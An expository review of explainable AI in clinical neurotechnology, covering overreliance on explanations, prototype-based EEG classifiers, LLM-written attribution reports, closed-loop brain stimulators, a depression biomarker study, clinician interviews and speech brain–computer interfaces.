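*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Few studies of medical explanations measure it. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept errors. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians went along with 86 per cent of deliberately wrong classifications.

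Much of the benefit that studies credit to explanations may come from the prediction itself. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Across the review, attributions were more often linked to better opinions of a system than to better decisions, while explanations that show similar cases had somewhat more promising results.

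*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of larger experiments, found equally mixed results. It included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, which would have excluded the sleep study. Of 13 studies that tested how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted a system less when it explained wrong advice, which is the effect an explanation should have. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", which means much the same as calibrated trust.

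Explanations can raise people's average accuracy without making them better at spotting a model's mistakes. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average score.

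Evidence that appears to support an answer can be especially persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians a language model that answered dermatology questions and cited its sources. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

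The researchers also asked the physicians whether the citations supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random, so physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the result raises concerns about displays like the one in the sleep study, which showed only evidence in favour of each suggestion.

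Experience offers some protection against misleading explanations and wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which explanations misled lay people more than experienced physicians. Jackson and colleagues also found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Experience may not be enough where experts disagree about the right answer, as the sleep scorers did, because a scorer who is unsure about a borderline arousal has little basis for rejecting the model's output.

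### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people consider the evidence for themselves before accepting an answer. The later check in the sleep study did this by requiring scorers to commit to their own marks first. The two studies in which Ud Din and colleagues found a safety benefit were also designed to prevent uncritical acceptance. One added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. A sleep display could do something similar by showing the attributions that counted against an arousal.

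The evidence on timing is mixed. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians did better when they saw the model's recommendation before making their own assessment. A first pass without the model also takes time, and six of the eight sleep scorers preferred help from the start. Busy clinics might make the same choice, although *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to time pressure and to highly reassuring explanations.

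A follow-up to the sleep study could give all scorers the same model suggestions for a recording but give explanations to only half the scorers, then swap the groups for the next recording. This would separate the effect of the explanations from differences between recordings. The study would still need suggestions that everyone agrees are wrong, which the model may already produce. Several scorers noticed that it sometimes marked arousals while the patient was awake, which the guidelines rule out. Researchers could count how often scorers accept those suggestions with and without explanations, using only stretches that several experts agree were wakefulness.

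## Similar recordings and written reports as explanations for EEG readers

The sleep scorers had to interpret attributions, which few doctors have been trained to do. Doctors are more used to comparing a patient with earlier patients or reading a colleague's report. ProtoPMed-EEG, a model for intensive care, shows its users stored recordings that resemble the patient's. EEG-Xplain calculates attributions for a foundation model and uses a language model to turn them into a written report.

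### Classifying by resemblance

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, a model that recognises harmful brain activity in critically ill patients. It sorts 50-second EEG samples into seizures, repeated sharp discharges (on one side of the head or both), rhythmic slow waves (on one side or both), and everything else. The labels came from 124 raters. Pairs of raters agreed on average on only 52 per cent of samples, so the team treated the majority vote as correct.

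A neural network turns each sample into a vector of 1,275 numbers. The model also stores 45 prototypes, which are the vectors of real recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled. The team's earlier preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), gives the formula for comparing a sample with a prototype:

similarity = 64 × cos θ

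Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. The similarity is 64 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The last layer then adds up the evidence from all 45 prototypes:

class score = Σ (similarity to prototype × prototype's connection to the class)

Before training, a seizure prototype has a connection weight of 1 to the seizure class and −1 to every other class, so a recording that resembles the prototype gets a higher seizure score and lower scores for the other classes. Training adjusts these weights, and a softmax turns the six scores into probabilities.

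In one example from the software's display, which shows similarity on a scale up to 1, the three most similar prototypes had similarities of 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760. The third added the most to the predicted class's score because it had the strongest connection to that class. The connections were 0.430, 0.371 and 0.548, and multiplying them by the similarities gives contributions of 0.39, 0.33 and 0.42.

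Training pulls each sample's vector towards a prototype of its own class and away from the others. The software periodically replaces each prototype with the vector of the most similar real recording, so that it can display that recording. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) likewise recommends prototypes that correspond to real patients, because a clinician can then look at an actual record.

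Fifteen of the prototypes lie between two classes. For example, one-sided discharges that repeat quickly tend to match a prototype between the one-sided discharge class and the seizure class. Discharges at two per second are more dangerous than those at one per second, so the match can give a doctor information relevant to treatment that isn't in the label.

### The case for building the explanation in

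The design follows an argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) by Rudin, who later helped lead the ProtoPMed-EEG project. An explanation that matched everything a black box computes would be the model itself, and nobody would need the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users cannot tell where. Even an explanation that reproduces every output can give the wrong reasons. For example, if a criminal-risk model uses only age and past crimes, a rule based on race might still closely predict its output, because age and past crimes are correlated with race.

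Rudin also objects to showing a heatmap only for the correct label. In one example, a network's heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph looked almost identical. Someone who saw only the first would think it explained the answer. On whether interpretable models are less accurate, Rudin reports that algorithms for predicting failures in New York's power grid differed by at most 1 per cent. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

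The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A deletion test measures something narrower, such as how far the output falls when one electrode is set to zero, and its result can be accurate without fully explaining the model.

ProtoPMed-EEG seems to meet the condition of similar accuracy. Its average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the black box it was built from. Barnett and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but when they resampled whole patients instead of single samples, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher AUROC in only 77 per cent of the resamples. SPaRCNet was also designed for ten-second samples, so some of the gain may come from using 50 seconds of EEG. ProtoPMed-EEG's AUROC was 0.85 on recordings from a second hospital.

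### Eight readers, with and without help

Barnett and colleagues tested the model on eight people who might have to read an EEG when no specialist is available. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several fields. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without, in random order. The help was one similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities.

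Average accuracy rose from 47 per cent without help to 71 per cent with it. All eight readers improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. With help, they recognised 65 per cent of the seizures, up from 45 per cent, but took about 32 seconds per sample, up from 25.

The study cannot show how much of this gain came from the prototype, because no participant saw the bar chart without it. In the earlier experiment with neurosurgeons, nearly all of the benefit came from the prediction. The black-box users whom TechTarget mentions as a comparison took part in a separate, earlier study. The team also chose samples on which experts largely agreed. These are a poor test of whether a prototype helps readers reject a wrong label, which is the main reason for showing one.

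All seven readers who answered a survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the session with help, but the results give little support for this. The three who had help first later scored 49 per cent on average without it, while the five who began without help scored 46 per cent. One reader commented that the model struggled most with finding a comparable EEG.

### Similar to whom?

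Barnett and colleagues' claim that their explanations have "perfect fidelity" to the model's decisions is true of the final sum, but the network that produces the 1,275 numbers is as opaque as SPaRCNet, which supplied its starting weights. They acknowledge that a clinician still has to guess how much the height or spacing of the discharges affected the similarity. The readers also saw only one of the 45 terms in the sum.

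Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed how far a model's measure of similarity can differ from a person's. They used ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype model that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts. After they added noise too faint to see, the model still named the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head.

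Their other experiment is closer to what could happen in a hospital. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. The model found strong similarities between compressed test photographs and the prototypes, but the similarities fell sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The model had learned to use traces of the compression, which a display of two similar birds did not reveal. An EEG model could likewise match two recordings because they came from the same type of amplifier, and a doctor who saw the two seizures side by side might not realize this.

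The problem remains common in this field. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on models of this type and found that the similarity score has no clear meaning because it does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced the match. Only four of the papers covered sequences, the category closest to EEG. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), a newer image model, still measures visual similarity with automatic scores because asking people was not feasible.

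Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) did ask people in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, a follow-up to ProtoPMed-EEG. They built ProtoEEG-kNN to detect epileptiform discharges. It compares a one-second sample with all 12,411 training samples and averages the experts' labels for the ten most similar. Its similarity score combines the network's vectors with three properties a doctor could check in each channel: the voltage's range, variance and frequency spectrum.

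Five EEG specialists ranked four possible matches for each of 100 samples, without knowing where the matches came from. Three of the matches were the top choices of different models, and the fourth was a random recording with the same label.

| Source of the match | Ranked most similar (per cent) | Model's accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random recording with the same label | 10.4 | – |
| EEG-ProtoPNet, with a fixed set of learned prototypes | 5.2 | 80.2 |
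| Deep kNN, an older nearest-neighbour method | 37.0 | 77.2 |
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4 | 81.2 |

EEG-ProtoPNet was almost as accurate as ProtoEEG-kNN, yet the specialists preferred a random recording to its matches, perhaps partly because EEG-ProtoPNet had far fewer recordings to choose from. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot infer from a model's accuracy that doctors will find its examples similar to the recording being classified.

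ProtoEEG-kNN's matches were better than the alternatives, but not necessarily good. The specialists preferred one of the other three matches more than half the time, and even the best of four matches may not be close. A reviewer of Tang and colleagues' paper made a similar point and noted that all the data came from a single dataset. The study also did not test whether better matches lead to better diagnoses.

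### From attributions to a written report

EEG-Xplain explains models that already exist. Ma and Wang fitted BIOT, LaBraM, CBraMod, EEGMamba and a fifth foundation model, EEGPT, with a common interface. Any of six attribution methods then fills in a table A with a row for each channel and a column for each stretch of time. Adding across a row or down a column gives the score for one channel c or one stretch p:

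channel score = Σₚ A(c, p)

time score = Σ꜀ A(c, p)

These sums keep the signs, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. A channel that contributes +3 towards "abnormal" in one second and −3 in the next gets a score of zero, the same as a channel that the model did not use.

For frequency, the program filters one band, such as alpha, out of one channel. It then applies integrated gradients along the path from the filtered recording to the original and adds up the results for that channel. Since nothing else differs between the two recordings, the total has to equal the difference in the model's output:

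band score = output for the original − output for the filtered recording

The band score is therefore a deletion test, and it correctly measures what happens when that band is missing. Comparing scores across bands is harder because the edits differ in size, as they did in Cao and colleagues' first test for alpha features.

The program then checks the rankings by masking the highest-scoring channels one after another and comparing the fall in output with the fall for a random order. It also masks each channel separately, which gives the correlations reported earlier, and measures how well the attribution methods agree. Finally, a language model receives the scores and test results as structured data or pictures. It is instructed to relate them to what is known about brain regions and rhythms, and to state how confident it is in uncertain conclusions.

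Ma and Wang tested the attributions but not the reports. They used only recordings that the model had classified correctly, with a probability of at least 0.7. The results therefore don't show what a doctor would read when the model is wrong.

### Agreement with the textbook

Ma and Wang report results for CBraMod and EEGMamba on the Mumtaz2016 dataset, which contains recordings from 34 people with depression and 30 healthy volunteers. With integrated gradients, CBraMod's most important channels for healthy people included all three channels at the back of the head that Ma and Wang had listed as typical. For depression, the top five channels were three frontal and two central. The attributions also correlated with the effect of masking each channel, at 0.98 and 0.97.

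Ma and Wang note that these regions agree with earlier research, but such agreement can easily happen by chance. Their list for depression contains six of the 19 channels. Five random channels would include at least one of the six 89 per cent of the time, and at least three 15 per cent of the time. The result for healthy people is more impressive, since five random channels would include all three listed channels only 1 per cent of the time.

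The standard is also flexible. A well-known marker of depression, a difference in alpha activity between the left and right frontal regions, did not appear in the maps, but Ma and Wang suggest the model probably uses it implicitly. If a missing marker counts as agreement, hardly any map could count against the model. Ma and Wang also treat slow frontal activity as a sign of depression, although it can come from the eyes.

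Ma and Wang's results for TUAB, a collection of normal and abnormal hospital recordings, include cases where plausibility and faithfulness don't match. LIME, one of the methods in the table, fits a simple linear model to a network's responses to many altered copies of a recording. The third column shows how many of the top five channels are on Ma and Wang's own list of clinically relevant channels.

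| Model and method | Top five channels | On the list | Correlation with the effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGPT with SHAP, abnormal | FP1, T3, T4, T5, T6 | 4 | 0.23 |
| EEGMamba with LIME, normal | Fp1–F3, Fp2–F4, P3–O1, T3–T5, T4–T6 | 1 | 0.98 |

A neurologist would probably accept the explanation for EEGPT, because abnormal activity often arises in the temporal lobes, under the T electrodes. However, it reveals little about which channels affected the output. The explanation for EEGMamba looks odd but predicts the effects of masking almost perfectly. Each row comes from only one person's recordings, but that is enough to show that an explanation can look plausible without accurately describing the model, and vice versa. A network can reach the right label in a way that no textbook on the disease mentions.

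The masking test also has limits. Occlusion, another of the six methods, works by masking parts of the input too, so it should do well on the test almost automatically. But for BIOT on normal recordings, its correlation was −0.41. A small difference in how occlusion and the test mask a channel may have reversed the ranking.

### Errors in the attribution and in the write-up

A report can be wrong because the attributions misrepresent how the decoder works or because the language model describes them inaccurately. If the attributions were right for 80 per cent of recordings and the language model described them accurately 90 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, 72 per cent of reports would be right at both steps.

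The errors may not be independent, because a language model can produce the explanation a doctor expects to read. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may reverse the sign of "counterintuitive" attributions. In a brain decoder, a counterintuitive attribution may be the only visible evidence of a shortcut. Suppose a depression decoder relies on blinks, and a faithful attribution points to slow activity above the eyes. A language model could describe this as the frontal slowing typical of depression. The report would list the correct electrodes and frequencies, but the reader would wrongly conclude that the decoder had used a brain signal.

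Developers can check some of the write-up automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text. The system compares these with the original table of attributions and sends any mismatches back for correction. This would catch a reversed sign but miss the mistake about blinks, because the numbers in that report are right and only the interpretation is wrong. It also cannot detect bad attributions, since it uses the table as its reference.

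Good writing makes such mistakes harder to notice. *NEURON* (2026) presents a system that writes clinical explanations, and compares its texts with the raw SHAP values behind them. The texts scored 0.79 for how much sense they made, compared with 0.27 for the raw values. The features they mentioned accounted for 94 per cent of the total attribution, but a text can mention a feature and still describe its effect incorrectly. The texts would presumably be just as readable if the SHAP values were unfaithful to the model.

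Ma and Wang go further and propose using the language model's judgement of physiological plausibility as supplementary evidence that the attributions are valid. That would favour the EEGPT explanation in the table over the EEGMamba one. A better test would be to shuffle the attributions among the channels, give them to the language model, and ask neurologists to compare the resulting reports with the real ones. If the neurologists found both equally convincing, the medical reasoning would be coming from the language model's general knowledge, much as a brain-to-text decoder can produce a fluent sentence from noise.

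## What clinicians ask of brain stimulators that adjust themselves

A closed-loop brain stimulator records brain activity through implanted electrodes, decodes the patient's state and adjusts the electrical stimulation to match, usually without a doctor checking the decoding first. It often does this at home or at night, with nobody watching. A doctor who reads a misleading EEG report, by contrast, can still disagree with it before treating the patient.

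Most deep brain stimulation is open-loop. A surgeon implants electrodes, a doctor chooses the settings, and the device keeps to them until the next appointment. Responsive stimulators for epilepsy instead detect abnormal brain activity and deliver pulses to stop seizures. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* reports that patients with one such device had about 44 per cent fewer seizures after a year and 75 per cent fewer by the ninth year. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes one patient with depression whose symptoms went into remission with a device that stimulated a brain region whenever it detected a pattern of fast activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

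A self-adjusting stimulator can also amplify its decoder's mistakes. Suppose a device raises the voltage whenever it detects a certain rhythm, and its own pulses leave a trace in the recording at the same frequency. A higher voltage leaves a larger trace, which the decoder wrongly registers as a worse symptom, so the device raises the voltage again.

### What fits on an implant

Explaining each decision takes computing power, which is scarce in an implant. Even estimating SHAP values requires running the decoder many times. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026), a review of closed-loop devices, found four studies that named real-time processing as a challenge and five that described hardware limits. More sophisticated seizure detectors, for example, drain the battery faster. Most of these problems concerned running the decoder itself, and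 an explanation method would add to the load.

A hospital computer could produce the explanation later only if the device kept the data. Karjagi, Fitoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Interval-Censored Likelihoods for Dequantizing Percept PC LFP Snapshots*, studied a commercial stimulator that can record at home. Its snapshot feature averages the signal into a frequency spectrum, rounds each amplitude to the nearest multiple of about 0.11 microvolts, and discards the waveform. If the true amplitude falls smoothly from 0.16 to 0.06 microvolts as frequency rises, the device stores 0.11 throughout. Standard software fits a falling curve to the spectrum, so the high-frequency end of this flat stretch stands above the curve and looks like a brain rhythm.

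To measure the effect of rounding, the researchers took full recordings made in the clinic from seven patients with depression and rounded the spectra in the same way. Of the peaks the software then found between 2 and 45 hertz, 20.6 per cent had no counterpart in the original spectra. The best correction method reduced this only to 18.3 per cent. Rounding left total power in the beta band (13–30 hertz) almost unchanged. An engineer could therefore trust a stored record of rising beta power, but a narrow peak at 38 hertz might be a rounding error, and nobody could check it against the original waveform.

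Four studies in the review proposed moving the computing to the cloud. That would ease the limits on memory and power, but it means sending a patient's brain recordings to outside servers. Schopp and colleagues expect privacy to remain a problem after the hardware limits are solved.

### Fourteen studies out of 161

The review by Schopp and colleagues covers 161 studies published between 2010 and 12 January 2025, the date of the search. Only 14 of them, or 9 per cent, used an explanation method. Six ranked the importance of the model's inputs, four used SHAP, two used similar measures of relevance, one used GradCAM, and one used a generative causal explainer. The reviewers read every study and counted explanation methods under any name, rather than searching for words such as "explainable", so differences in vocabulary are unlikely to account for the low figure.

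Even the count of 14 studies may overstate how often researchers explain what a running device does. One of the studies ranked factors such as age and body mass index for predicting complications of surgery, which doctors need to do before there is any feedback loop to explain. On the other hand, the review left out devices that follow a simple threshold rule, which a clinician can read off a screen, although the rule doesn't explain why the signal goes with the symptom. The search was also too early to include most of the work on EEG foundation models.

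### A signal of recovery from depression

The generative causal explainer comes from the most ambitious of the 14 studies, *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain, in ten people whose depression had resisted other treatments. After 24 weeks, nine of the ten had at least halved their scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard interview-based rating of depression, and seven were in remission. The study had no control group.

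Doctors who adjust these stimulators have to work out whether a patient is relapsing and needs a higher voltage, or is just having a bad week. The researchers wanted a brain signal that doctors could use to tell the two apart. They had usable recordings from six patients and built the decoder on five of them, all of whom had recovered in the typical way. Each week they switched the stimulation off for several minutes, recorded from both sides of the brain, and cut the recording into ten-second segments. They described each segment with 20 numbers, including the power in six frequency bands on each side.

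The team labelled segments from weeks 1–4 "sick" and segments from weeks 21–24 "stable response", then trained a neural network to tell them apart. When trained on four patients and tested on the fifth, the network had an average AUROC of 0.87.

The explainer then had to find out what the network was using. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, designed the method around a second model that compresses each input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Training divides these numbers into a group α, which should affect the classifier's output Y, and a group β, which should only help to rebuild the data. It maximises

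C(α, Y) + λD

D measures how closely the rebuilt data resemble real data, and λ sets the weight given to D. C is the mutual information between α and the output Y, which is the average of log [p(α, Y) / (p(α)p(Y))]. Suppose α is high half the time, and the classifier outputs "sick" exactly when α is high. The probability of "high and sick" is then ½, but it would be ¼ if the two were independent. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. If α had no bearing on the output, C would be zero.

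Once the model is trained, researchers can vary α, rebuild the data and see which features change together. The term D keeps the rebuilt data realistic, which avoids the problem caused by setting electrodes to zero.

In the depression study, α was a single number, and a high value meant "sick". As it moved towards "stable response", power rose in several bands, most in alpha and beta on the left and in high beta and gamma (30–40 hertz) on the right. When the researchers replaced α with random values, the classifier's performance fell. Randomising the other numbers made no such difference, which is good evidence that the explanation is faithful to the classifier.

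The word "causal" in the method's name applies only to the classifier. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose to explain the classifier's output rather than what is actually true, and they caution that the causal reading depends on their modelling assumptions. The result does not show that rising beta power causes recovery.

### What else changed in five months

In all five patients, the "sick" recordings came from the first month and the "stable" ones from the last, so a classifier given only the date would have scored perfectly. Anything that drifted over the five months could have helped the network, including healing around the electrodes, the accumulated effect of stimulation, or changes in the equipment. Some recordings contained a drifting device artifact in the beta and gamma bands, where the explainer found some of the largest changes. Alagapan and colleagues filtered it out, but an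 explanation that points to beta power cannot show whether any of the artifact remained.

The best evidence against simple drift comes from the sixth patient, who began the study nearly free of symptoms and relapsed after about four months. The marker, which the team had trained without this patient's data, started on the healthy side and crossed into "sick" at week 12, five weeks before the Hamilton score did. A marker that only tracked time would have moved in the opposite direction. Over the 24 weeks, the marker and the Hamilton score agreed 75 per cent of the time.

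After eight voltage increases, the marker also shifted towards recovery by the following week, while the Hamilton scores showed no consistent change. The researchers take this as a sign that the brain was already responding, but it could also mean that the marker partly measures the dose. When another patient's marker improved well before the Hamilton score did, the researchers attributed the difference to anxiety rather than core symptoms of depression, and the psychiatrist's notes supported them. But if an early warning is treated as a correct prediction, and an early sign of recovery is explained by anxiety raising the Hamilton score, few disagreements could count against the marker. Recordings from patients who stay depressed after 24 weeks of stimulation would be a harder test. If their marker also moved towards "stable", it would be tracking time or treatment instead of recovery.

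In all five patients, low beta power fell during the first month of stimulation and later rose above its starting level. A self-adjusting stimulator programmed to treat falling beta as a sign of worsening would raise the voltage during a phase that these patients went through on their way to recovery.

### From marker to device

In the 2023 study, psychiatrists chose every voltage and the researchers calculated the marker afterwards, so the marker did not control the stimulation. NIH's *Researchers discover biomarker for tracking depression recovery* announced that the team was checking the result in a second group of patients at Mount Sinai. The rounding study by Karjagi and colleagues is part of the same team's later work on home recordings.

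Other groups have found different markers. *Aperiodic (1/f) Neural Activity Robustly Tracks Symptom Severity Changes in Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2025) reports that the slope of the background spectrum changed with symptom severity in all five participants. In *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, lower theta power at another stimulation site predicted a better outcome. Doctors don't yet have an agreed signal to look for, though these markers could all be valid, since the studies recorded from different places and asked different questions.

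Whether the treatment works is also unsettled. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* notes that the first large multicentre trial of stimulation at the subcallosal cingulate missed its main goal. In November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University announced a closed-loop system called DeepAxtiv. All six patients responded and five reached remission, according to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), but the team had no control group and had not published a paper. In one patient, symptoms changed markedly when doctors switched the stimulation off and eased when they switched it back on. This suggests the stimulation helped that patient, though the team reported no blinding. Switching it off and on did not test whether adjusting the stimulation to brain signals helped.

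*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial designed to answer that question. Patients with depression switch between stimulation controlled by a personal brain marker and stimulation on a fixed intermittent schedule, in random order and without knowing which they are getting. If they do equally well on both, the marker adds nothing to treatment, even if its explanation is convincing.

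### Twenty clinicians

Many clinicians ask for this kind of evidence. For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland, all of whom work with closed-loop devices. The table shows how many raised each point.

| Point | Clinicians, out of 20 |
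|---|---|
| Strongest concerns were about the output: safety, benefit to patients and clinical relevance | 11 |
| Saw little value in details such as the type of algorithm or number of layers | 9 |
| Wanted charts or statistics describing the training data | 9 |
| Wanted AI to support clinical judgement, not replace it | 8 |
| Wanted clearly defined safety boundaries | 7 |
| Accepted that the models are opaque but were open to using them | 6 |
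| Doubted that training data cover the full range of symptoms | 4 |
| Raised explanation tools, such as rankings of inputs, without prompting | 3 |

Clinicians wanted safety boundaries in the form of hard limits on what a device may do by itself, for instance while the patient is driving. They also asked about training data. Tremor varies widely in Parkinson's disease, and a neurologist wants to know whether the model was trained on data from patients like the one being treated. One clinician thought that engineers need an explanation of how the machine reached its result, because they have to repair it and decide when to retire it, but that doctors can do without one.

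These numbers reflect what clinicians brought up in interviews of about half an hour. Seventeen did not mention explanation tools unprompted, but that does not mean they rejected them. The discussion was largely hypothetical, since few AI-driven closed-loop systems are in routine use. The interviewers spoke only to doctors, and a patient whose mood depends on the device may want a different kind of explanation.

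### The hormone that stood in for a drug

One of the 20 described a project in which an algorithm's predictions turned out to depend on a hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level only showed who was taking a certain medication, which doctors gave only to very sick patients.

Such a stand-in can pass an ordinary test. Suppose a hospital has 100 very sick patients and 100 others, and 80 of the very sick and 10 of the others take the drug. A model that labels patients "very sick" whenever they have the altered hormone level correctly classifies 80 of the first group and 90 of the second, or 85 per cent overall. It would score about the same on new patients from the same hospital. At a hospital that prescribes the drug to half of each group, it would be right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

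Testing at the second hospital would expose the failure even if no one could explain the model. But someone has to think of testing there, and a developer who knows that the model relies on the hormone knows which hospitals to try. The developer also knows what to fix, which they couldn't learn from a falling score alone.

The clinician could spot the problem because the explanation named a hormone, an input doctors understand. If it had named left beta power, few doctors could have called it nonsense, even if a drug had caused it. Schopp and colleagues call this "dual-layer opacity", since neither the model nor its input is easy to interpret. Faithful attributions would therefore not be enough to catch a stand-in. Researchers would also need recordings that separate the possible causes, such as ones from patients whose medication changed while their mood did not.

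### Can testing replace explanation?

The ethicist Alex John London, whom Schopp and colleagues quote, argues that opaque machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". Psychiatrists prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it steadies mood. Several of the interviewed clinicians made the same point about deep brain stimulation, which helps people with Parkinson's disease although nobody fully understands why. On this view, using a device is justified if good trials have shown that it benefits patients and it cannot exceed safe limits. Demanding an explanation as well could keep a useful treatment from patients, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation could make an ineffective treatment look sound.

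The comparison with drugs is weaker for a device that chooses its own dose. A lithium tablet contains the same dose whatever the patient's brain is doing, but a closed-loop stimulator's dose depends on a decoder, whose accuracy can change when an electrode shifts, the patient starts a new medicine or the manufacturer updates the software. A trial tests the device only under the conditions that arise during the trial.

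Safety limits protect against only some errors. Suppose a stimulator for depression can choose any voltage between 3 and 5 volts. If the decoder mistakes a relapse for recovery and lowers the voltage to 3, the device stays within its limits while the patient gets worse. The device would need another rule, such as alerting a doctor whenever the voltage stays near either limit for several days.

The argument from drugs also assumes large trials, which implants rarely get. In the review, 53 of the studies reported groups of fewer than five people. A failure that affects one patient in 50 would probably not appear in a trial of ten. Trials this small may not reveal a decoder's stand-ins, so developers have more reason to look inside it. *Bridging electrophysiological markers from preclinical to clinical neuropsychiatric research* also calls for replication and independent validation before any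 marker guides decisions about individual patients.

A blinded comparison with fixed stimulation is more useful to a clinician deciding whether to switch on the adaptive mode than a ranking of frequency bands. An engineer investigating why a patient deteriorated needs the decoder's input. A stimulator could save the raw signal from the minute before each change in voltage. Each saved minute would take up about 100 kilobytes, compared with 146 megabytes for a full day, assuming the 2023 study's rate of 422 measurements a second, one channel on each side of the brain and two bytes per measurement. The engineer could then rerun the decoder on a hospital computer, without battery or time limits, and test whether it had responded to the patient's brain or to the stimulator's own pulses.

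## People who speak through a brain implant

Unlike patients with a self-adjusting stimulator, people who speak through an implant can usually tell whether it has decoded their brain activity correctly, because they know what they were trying to say, although their listeners do not.

### From electrodes to a voice

Researchers have published an unusually detailed record of one user, a man they call T15. He has ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and strangers cannot understand his speech. In 2023, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he used them at home for more than 3,800 hours.

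If T15 tries to say "I won't take part", software counts the electrical spikes from nerve cells near each electrode and measures the signal's power every 20 milliseconds, which gives 512 numbers each time. Every 80 milliseconds, a transformer turns these numbers into probabilities for 39 English phonemes (speech sounds), for silence, and for a "blank", which means no new phoneme has begun. Software then merges repeats and drops blanks, so a sequence such as W, W, blank, OW, N, N, T becomes W-OW-N-T, or "won't".

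A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sentences that fit these probabilities and are likely in English. The words appear on a screen as T15 speaks. When he finishes, the software processes the recording again and lists the 100 most likely sentences, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the study. A large language model rescores them, using his recent sentences as context. This final step typically takes about 1.8 seconds. T15 can then paste the sentence into an email or have it read aloud in a synthetic voice modelled on his own before the illness.

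Accuracy has improved quickly. The table shows results from tests in which participants tried to say sentences shown on a screen.

| Year | Vocabulary | Wrong words (per cent) | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | 25.6 | 15 |
| 2023 | 125,000 | 23.8 | 62 |
| 2024 | 125,000 | 2.5 | 32 |
| 2026, trying to speak aloud | 125,000 | Under 1 | 31 |
| 2026, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 3.5 | 50 |

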